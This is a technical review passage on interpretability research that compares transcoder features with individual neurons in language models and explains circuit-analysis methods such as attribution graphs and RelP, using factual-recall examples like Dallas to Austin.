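$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{\hat P(w)}$$

The variance a copy leaves unexplained and the change it causes in the model's predictions are both zero for a perfect copy, but they can rank two imperfect copies in opposite orders. Suppose a layer's output is (10, 1), its average output is zero, and only the second entry affects the next-token prediction. A copy that outputs (10, 0) leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained and may change the prediction, while a copy that outputs (0, 1) leaves about 99% unexplained and doesn't change the prediction.

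Something like this happened with pruned neurons. Without any correction, they did badly on both measures in Gemma 3 4B, and their FVU was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear correction for the pruned output $y_k$:

$$\hat y=W_{\text{recon}}\,y_k+b$$

With this correction, the pruned neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, though the transcoders still reconstructed the layer's output better. Adding a skip connection to the neurons improved the reconstruction but not the model's predictions. Other models showed the same pattern. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore improves its reconstruction without improving the model's predictions.

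The correction is much smaller than a transcoder. In Gemma 3 4B, its matrix has about 6.6 million weights per layer, while a transcoder with 262,144 features has over 1.3 billion. But the comparison also favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to preserve the model's predictions, and the transcoders had no such training. A transcoder with the same correction might close some of the gap.

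### What the other features contribute

To find out whether the remaining transcoder features describe the layer's computation, Shabalin and Piotrowski used its Jacobian, the matrix that shows how each entry of the output responds to a tiny change in each entry of the input. For a transcoder, this matrix is a sum over the active features,

$$J=\sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^{\top}$$

where $e_f$ is the reading vector of feature $f$ and $d_f$ its writing vector. This makes it possible to calculate the contribution of any group of features separately.

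In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real layer's. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, and all the other features together reached about 0.05. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoders. Neurons have a built-in advantage on this measure, because the real layer's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons. The measure also covers only tiny changes to the layer's input. A transcoder that scores poorly could still predict the effect of a large change, such as swapping the Space Needle for the Eiffel Tower, if it matches the layer's outputs for both landmarks.

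Neuron features also made up a large share of the features that recurred in a second training run, about three-quarters at a width of 32,000 and just under half at a width of 1 million. These transcoders use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Many of their other features had hardly been trained. The median cosine similarity between a feature's final reading vector and its random starting point was 0.48 for these features and close to zero for neuron features.

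However, the result depends on the kind of transcoder. The published transcoders for Gemma 3 are JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. In one JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred in a second run, but only 13,000 of the 262,000 matched a neuron, so at least four-fifths of the recurring features did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these unmatched features. Their recurrence weakens the idea that everything in a transcoder except its copies of neurons is arbitrary, although features can also recur because the training text or method makes them likely.

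A further experiment shows that two transcoders can read very different directions and reproduce the layer almost equally well, so the training objective does little to determine those directions. When the researchers started the reading vectors at the neurons' effective encoders, 92% of features ended with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% when the vectors started at random. In one such comparison, the unexplained variance rose only from about 0.195 to 0.209.

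### Narrow concepts and weak activations

Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski show this by applying the test with two-word phrases, such as "social security", to both transcoder features and neurons. The table gives the share of phrases whose best detector in the first six layers responded most strongly to text containing the phrase.

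| Model | Learned features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 0.6% |

In Gemma, the information needed to detect a phrase was spread across several neurons. A single neuron detected a phrase with an average AUC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and eight neurons together reached 0.98 to 0.99. A single transcoder feature did almost as well as the eight neurons.

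The result depends heavily on how the transcoder is trained. The 21.7% for Qwen comes from a Matryoshka transcoder, whose training also requires smaller subsets of its features to work on their own. An ordinary TopK transcoder for the same model detected the phrases about equally well but matched only 2.6% of them in this test.

On broader concepts, however, neurons did better than learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared them on the 113 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). In Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron beat the best transcoder feature on 70 tasks, lost on 18 and roughly tied on the rest. Neurons also scored higher on average in every other model tested. But the best neuron or feature for a task can be misleading. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the best SAE feature for telling whether a historical figure was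 male responded to references to women, and some other top features had no apparent connection to their task.

Neurons also do worse than transcoder features when weaker activations are included. In a sorting test, a language model sees ten excerpts for each of two units and has to decide which unit another excerpt activated. When the test used only the excerpts that activated the units most strongly, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. When it used excerpts from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. This agrees with the earlier automatic scores and helps explain how neurons can look interpretable in one study and not in another.

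A transcoder can find features that are more specific than individual neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". A transcoder trained on this layer had features that responded only to "red" in their strongest examples. One feature's writing vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons, compared with 0.73 for the best neuron alone. The feature seems to combine what several imprecise neurons have in common. This example covers only one prompt, and Shabalin and Piotrowski remain unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

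### Which unit to use

Neurons are a better starting point than learned features in late layers. They need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues also found that, for grammatical agreement, circuits of neurons were as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. Researchers should separate each neuron's positive and negative activations and concentrate on the strong ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping the 64 or so strongest per token when comparing neurons with a dictionary.

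Much of the evidence about factual recall points to the last token of the subject in earlier layers, where neuron features are rare. Individual transcoder features also detect two-word phrases like "Space Needle", whereas neurons mostly detect such phrases in groups. A transcoder is therefore more likely than a search through single neurons to provide one unit for a particular landmark, though Yona and colleagues found neurons for some famous names in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B. Before treating such a feature as part of the model, researchers can check whether it recurs in a second training run and whether ablating it changes the answer.

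Transcoders may be a poor choice for mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons across its experts, so a typical transcoder with 262,144 features has only about two per neuron, or one for each sign of each neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the layer, which in practice rules them out for these models. They trained one on a single layer, and its features matched only 25.6% of the neurons. The neurons in these models may also be more specialized. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the strongest example for neurons in the routed experts contained the target phrase in 20.1% of cases, close to the result for Qwen3-4B's Matryoshka transcoder.

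## How neuron and direction results compare with circuit analysis

A neuron or transcoder feature that responds to the Space Needle is one part of the computation that leads to "Seattle". Finding it doesn't show which earlier parts activate it or which later parts use its output. In circuit analysis, researchers try to trace these connections from the prompt to the answer.

### Nodes, edges and two scores

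A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation. Its nodes are parts of the model, such as attention heads, whole feed-forward layers, neurons or features, and its edges are the effects of one node on another. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, since it may have an effect at the token "le" and none at "of".

Two nodes can share an edge even if they are many layers apart, because each layer reads the sum of everything written to the residual stream before it. Researchers can cut one edge by changing one term of that sum in the input to a single node. For example, they can remove layer 5's output from the input to layer 17 while the other layers still receive it.

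To score a circuit, researchers pick a measure $m$ of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Seattle" minus the logit of "Paris", and average it over many prompts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compare the full model $M$ with three ablated versions of it. $m(C)$ is the result when they ablate everything outside the circuit $C$, $m(M\setminus C)$ the result when they ablate only the circuit, and $m(\varnothing)$ the result when they ablate every node. The two scores are

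$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{Completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0, although the name "completeness" suggests that higher is better. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.1.

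Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient to produce the answer, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary if the model has backups. For example, if either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness, measured after ablating the circuit, is also 1 because the other neuron still produces the answer. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer.

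### Circuits of heads and whole layers

The circuit for the sentences about John and Mary consisted of attention heads. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for circuits of this coarse kind for facts. Their nodes are the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium, together with the input and the output. They set each edge $e$ to zero in turn and measured how much the right answer $o$ suffered:

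$$S(e)=\log P(o)-\log P_{\text{without } e}(o)$$

If the score was below a threshold, they removed the edge for good and went on to the next. What remained was one circuit per relation, with between 92 and 573 edges. They then ran each circuit alone and counted how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens:

| Relation | Facts used to find the circuit: full model | Same facts: circuit alone | New facts: full model | New facts: circuit alone |
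|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, language | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Landmark, country | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Country, capital | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fruit, inside colour | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of 14 relations | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Each circuit contained less than 10% of the graph, and random circuits of the same size scored zero. Yao and colleagues suggest that circuits sometimes beat the full model because other components add noise. But the rise from 0.16 to 0.75 could also come from a circuit that promotes the same ten common languages for every country, which would often pass this test without matching countries to their languages. The relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia behave much like this.

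Individual traces are more informative than these averages. For "The official language of France is", "French" becomes the top token at the end of the prompt after feed-forward layer 17. The circuit shows three heads feeding that layer. One reads the word "language" and promotes related words. Another reads "France", and its output already contains "French". Layer 17 therefore combines and strengthens information from elsewhere, and the link between the country and the language came from the head that reads "France" or from something earlier at that word. A search for the most important layer might nevertheless place the fact in layer 17.

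The researchers also traced models after an edit. In one example, they used ROME to change the answer for a subject with "Controller" in its name to "Intel". Before the edit, a head in layer 15 copied "Controller" to the end of the prompt. Afterward, the same head delivered "Intel". The edit had put a new signal at the subject, and the existing circuit carried it onward, as we would expect from an override.

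This also helps explain why edited facts fail in longer chains of reasoning. After an edit changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, the model answered "China" when asked for the capital of his home country. The head that used to extract the final answer now extracted the edited word. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) describes a later editing method, CaKE, that uses circuits to guide the model to reason with the new fact.

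A circuit whose nodes are whole layers can't show what the thousands of neurons inside layer 17 do. That requires smaller nodes, and there are far too many of those to ablate one at a time.

### Features as nodes

Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to divide the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small model, into features. They treated each feature as a node and added another node for the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. To avoid testing every node separately, they estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest such estimate, attribution patching, is

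$$\text{effect of node } a\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

where the two activations come from a pair of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every node at once. Because it was poor in the earliest layers, they switched to integrated gradients.

On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. For several years this was a strong argument for learned features, but the comparison has two weaknesses. An error node stands for a whole vector, so adding one to a feature circuit can contribute more than adding a single neuron. The paper also counts any coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, including the output coordinates that have no preferred basis.

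Making the circuit easier to read also made it less accurate. To get one small enough to label by hand, the researchers raised the threshold, which left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lies outside them. The roles of those nodes do make sense together. Some features detect whether the subject is plural, others detect the end of the clause between subject and verb, and late ones promote matching verbs.

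### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the attribution graph, which explains one answer to one prompt. Its nodes come from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, as in an ordinary transcoder, but can write to the output of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\,l}=\sum_{k\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,a^{k}$$

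Here $a^k$ contains the feature strengths at layer $k$, and $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the imitation of feed-forward layer $l$. Without this arrangement, a graph may contain long chains in which one layer's "Copenhagen" feature activates the next layer's "Copenhagen" feature. In one comparison, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. However, the cross-layer graph's structure differs from the model's, so if the model builds up its representation of Copenhagen over seven layers, the graph does not show those steps.

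The method works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save its attention weights, normalization factors and feed-forward outputs.
2. Replace the feed-forward layers with transcoder features. At every layer and position, add an error node that makes up the difference from the real output, so that the replacement gives exactly the model's own answer.
3. Hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their saved values. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
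4. Calculate each edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the source's strength and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them, including those through attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the answer.
6. Read texts that activate the remaining features, label them, and group those that play the same role into "supernodes".
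7. Change a group's activation in the original model and check whether the other groups and the answer respond as the graph predicts.

An invented graph for "The Space Needle is in the city of" shows how the fifth step works:

| Source | Target | Contribution | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Space Needle" feature | "say Seattle" feature | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 60% |
| "city" feature | "say Seattle" feature | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 20% |
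| Error node | "say Seattle" feature | 1 | 20% |
| "say Seattle" feature | Logit of "Seattle" | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 75% |
| "city" feature | Logit of "Seattle" | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 25% |

To get a node's influence, multiply the shares along each path to the answer and add up the paths. The "Space Needle" feature has an influence of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The "city" feature has two paths, for a total of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.40. The error node has 0.15, which nobody can trace any further, because error nodes have no inputs. In a real graph, where the matrix $A$ contains all the shares, the influences are the entries of

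$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to a fact in a small 18-layer model, which completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The graph had two main paths. In one, features for "plays" and "sport" promoted sports in general. In the other, features for Michael Jordan promoted basketball and counted against football. Suppressing the features in either path strongly affected the answer but had less effect on the other path's features, so the paths run largely in parallel. This agrees well with the additive account that Chughtai and colleagues had reached by decomposing attention heads in another model.

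### From Dallas to Austin in transcoder features

The best-known attribution graph is for a question that needs two facts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". It might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

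The researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features. After they grouped features, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, and "capital" features activating "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both fed a "say Austin" group. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the two explanations aren't mutually exclusive.

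They then inhibited each group in the model itself by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Without "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

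In the most convincing test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They traced the same question about Oakland and found a corresponding group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only linked Dallas directly to Austin, replacing the state should not have produced the new state's capital. The first lookup supplies a state, and a later step uses whatever state it receives to find the capital. Measuring which layers matter for "Austin" would not have separated these two steps.

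The strength of these interventions and the choice of examples are both reasons for some caution. Setting a feature to a negative multiple of its original value does more than ablate it, and swapping in a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are among the successes.

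Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

### Scoring neurons with RelP

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its errors carry over into every graph built with it. Arora and colleagues therefore asked whether the model's own neurons could replace transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features, but they had selected neurons by how strongly they were active and had not tested the same gradient-based tracing with neurons in place of features.

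A better gradient mattered because an ordinary one can miss a contribution entirely. The Swish function, for example, has a minimum value of about −0.28 at an input of about −1.28. The curve is flat there, so the gradient times the input is zero even though the function contributes to the result. Integrated gradients reduces this problem, but it needs several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models.

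*RelP* (2025) avoids the problem by treating part of each nonlinear function as a constant. Swish multiplies its input $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At −1.28 the second factor is 0.218, and if we freeze it there, the gradient is 0.218. Multiplied by −1.28, this gives −0.28, which is exactly the function's value. The method also freezes the attention weights and the denominator in the normalization step. The score of a neuron with activation $v$ is then

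$$\mathrm{RelP}(v)=v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}$$

For a pair of prompts, the difference between the neuron's two activations takes the place of the first $v$.

Gated layers need one more rule because they multiply two values computed from the same input. If these values are $2x$ and $x$, with a frozen factor of 1, the neuron's activation is $2x^2$. At $x=3$ the activation is 18, but multiplying the gradient, $4x=12$, by the input gives 36, twice the correct amount. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two such values. With this rule, the scores in each layer add up to the same total, and a single backward pass is enough to compute them.

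Freezing makes the scores approximate, so researchers have to check them against real interventions. *RelP* reports that its scores on 100 prompts like the one about John and Mary matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching scores did, especially for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. The tests covered GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues used RelP to find neurons for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 pairs of sentences for the search and 40 others for evaluation. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but RelP removed this difference. The earlier figure of 1,500 neurons therefore probably reflects the chosen coordinates and the scoring method as much as the neurons themselves, although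 it also came from a much smaller model.

The advantage disappears for coarser nodes. On a benchmark of circuits made of attention heads and whole layers, RelP and a version of attribution patching had the same average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random circuits.

The connections between neurons were much less sparse than the neurons themselves. When the researchers started from the 1,000 best neurons and removed edges, they needed about 100,000 edges for a faithfulness above 0.8, which is too many to read in a diagram. A list of 200 neurons locates a behaviour quite precisely but doesn't yet explain how the neurons produce it.

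### From Dallas to Austin in neurons

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had trained to follow instructions. RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | What their descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|---|
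| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un", in one case |

These groups match the ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the model and the kind of node are different. The researchers knew those categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons, which makes the agreement less surprising. The interventions, which multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, are better evidence. Intervening on any group except "state" changed the model's top answer as expected. When "Texas" was suppressed, for instance, the model named the capitals of other states. The exception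 may only mean that "capital" and "Dallas" are enough to identify the answer without the word "state".

The table also shows how imprecise single neurons are. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas. One responds mostly to Houston, and the other to places all over Texas. They may identify the city in combination with other neurons, but each represents something closer to a topic than an entity.

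One neuron in layer 23, whose description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had an effect across all 50 questions about state capitals. By scaling its activation between zero and twice the normal value, the researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. In the circuit, the neuron belongs to the step that turns a state into its capital. It helps with many different capitals, and information about Texas is still available when the answer switches. A search for neurons that raise the probability of "Austin" would probably have found this neuron too, but might have listed it as a place where the fact about Austin is stored.

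### Letting a language model group the nodes

Labelling and grouping one graph by hand can take a researcher an hour or two. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini for this work. The model first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and then sorts the descriptions into named groups. Annotating a small graph costs about 5 cents, and a large one about 60 cents.

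They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries, using single-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B. In 97 graphs, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate state or country. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the remaining graph contained none after pruning. Suppressing these groups made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely. The two-step pattern therefore extends beyond the Dallas question, at least to others with this wording.

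Patel and colleagues also ran the same questions with the model's neurons as nodes:

| Nodes | Average per graph | Sorted into a group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |
| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |

The shares exaggerate the difference, because the researchers kept more neurons so that the number in groups would be similar, and adding weaker neurons lowers the share. But the neuron graphs also lacked some groups that the transcoder graphs had. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont and the neuron graph did not. On the Wilmington prompt, the neuron graph lacked groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. This fits the earlier finding that single transcoder features can pick out narrow concepts, while neurons mostly do so in groups. Several neurons together may therefore still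 carry the information about Vermont.

Labels can describe the parts of a circuit well without explaining how it works. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size. When GPT-5 mini annotated about 200 graphs of addition problems, only 12 of its 1,885 group names referred to an arithmetic mechanism, and most named a digit or a plus sign. The groups still scored 87% on a test where another model had to pick out a member of a group from its description, with chance at 10%. That test measures whether a group's members belong together, so groups can score well even if their names don't explain how the model adds.

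The researchers also annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model rate how interesting each graph was. They read the ten rated highest and found two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write the name of a river.

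### The same behaviour from a changing circuit

Every circuit described so far comes from a fully trained model. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M that started from different random weights. Pythia-1B's accuracy changed little after the first 2% of training. It chose the right verb in 99.0% of sentence pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and in 94.8% at the end.

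The models' internal workings changed a good deal during training. Early on, two attention heads in layer 15 carried information about singular and plural from the subject to the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and neurons that had worked with the old heads gradually switched to it. The researchers generally needed fewer neurons at the subject to control half of the behaviour as training went on, although in Pythia-1B the number went from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000 and back to 41 at step 50,000. None of the models had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 as at the end of training.

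The finished Pythia-1B needed strikingly few parts. The researchers assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head, and measured it with two scores based on the gap $G$ between the log-probabilities of the right and the wrong verb:

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{ablated}}}{G},\qquad \text{Sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G-G_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $G_{\text{ablated}}$ is the gap after they set the circuit's activations to their averages. $G_{\text{swapped}}$ is the gap after they replaced those activations with the ones from a sentence whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and $G_{\text{other}}$ is the gap for that other sentence. The normal gap was 3.48. Ablating the circuit reduced it to 0.76, for a necessity of 78%. Swapping the activations took it to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the other sentence, for a sufficiency of 83%. The scores were similar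 on real sentences from Wikipedia.

The counts of 18 neurons in Pythia and 200 in Llama don't show how many neurons each model needs for agreement. Faithfulness requires the circuit to work while everything else is ablated, whereas sufficiency is a much easier condition because the rest of the model runs normally. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues also chose some neurons by hand, and they don't regard the circuit as the complete mechanism. For example, they left out the first feed-forward layer because ablating it does general damage.

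Their results still matter for facts. Hakimi and colleagues found that the heads involved in factual recall also changed during the training of OLMo-7B, and similar changes occur among the neurons of the agreement circuit. A behaviour can stay the same while the parts that produce it change, so a circuit describes one model at one point in its training. Further training could move the steps that produce "Seattle" to other components without changing the answer.

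### The levels side by side

Much of the apparent disagreement between the methods comes from differences in what they vary and what they keep constant.

| Level | Unit | Intervention | Held fixed | Typical coverage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | Output of one or several layers at a token | Restore a clean activation after adding noise to the subject | Every other word of the prompt | Averages over about 1,000 facts | Which neurons matter, and what later parts do with the output |
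| Neuron | One hidden unit | Ablate, suppress or amplify it | The other neurons, while scoring | One fact or entity in several wordings | Groups of neurons, backups, and the source of the neuron's input |
| Direction | A probe's direction or a dictionary feature | Steer, ablate or patch along it | The set of directions, once training ends | A labelled set of texts | How the model computes the direction, and concepts outside the labels or dictionary |
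| Coarse circuit | Heads and whole layers | Cut edges | Nothing while the circuit runs, apart from the cuts | One relation or task | The steps inside each layer |
| Attribution graph | Transcoder features | Inhibit or swap groups of features | Attention weights, normalization and errors | One prompt | Why attention reads where it does, and whatever is in the error nodes |
| Neuron circuit | Hidden units at each token | Ablate the rest, or steer groups | Attention weights and parts of the nonlinear functions, while scoring | One task or one prompt | The choice of where to attend, and neurons without a clear description |

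Results from one row often fill a gap in another. Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL showed that the middle feed-forward layers at the last subject token matter for recall, but it didn't show what they compute there. The graph for Michael Jordan has a complicated set of features at the token "Jordan", including one in the first layers that responds to the full name. A separate path then leads from these features to the sport. An entity cell would be a node near the start of such a path, and the plural neuron that Niu and colleagues found in BERT would be near the end of one.

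For factual recall, the most serious gap comes from freezing the attention weights. A graph for the Space Needle would show what attention carried to "of", but not why a head read from "le" rather than another word. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which freezing the weights leaves out the whole explanation. When the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph in effect shows that it answered "B" because the letter B marked the correct option. It doesn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because that depends on the attention weights. Ameisen and colleagues also kept those weights fixed in their interventions, so the tests can't reveal the omission.

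Attribution graphs also contain only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are suppressed by features for well-known people. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to notice that the "unable to answer" features are inactive, usually by comparing the graph with one for an invented name.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the replacement works like the model by changing features in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for predicting effects over the next few layers than for explaining a long chain. Neuron circuits have no reconstruction error, though RelP uses approximations to select the neurons.

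Extending graphs from one prompt to many facts is also difficult because the features that promote a word can differ between contexts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger transcoders had narrower features. If "say Seattle" divides in the same way, two wordings of the question about the Space Needle may produce graphs with few features in common, and someone would still have to decide whether the two graphs describe the same step.
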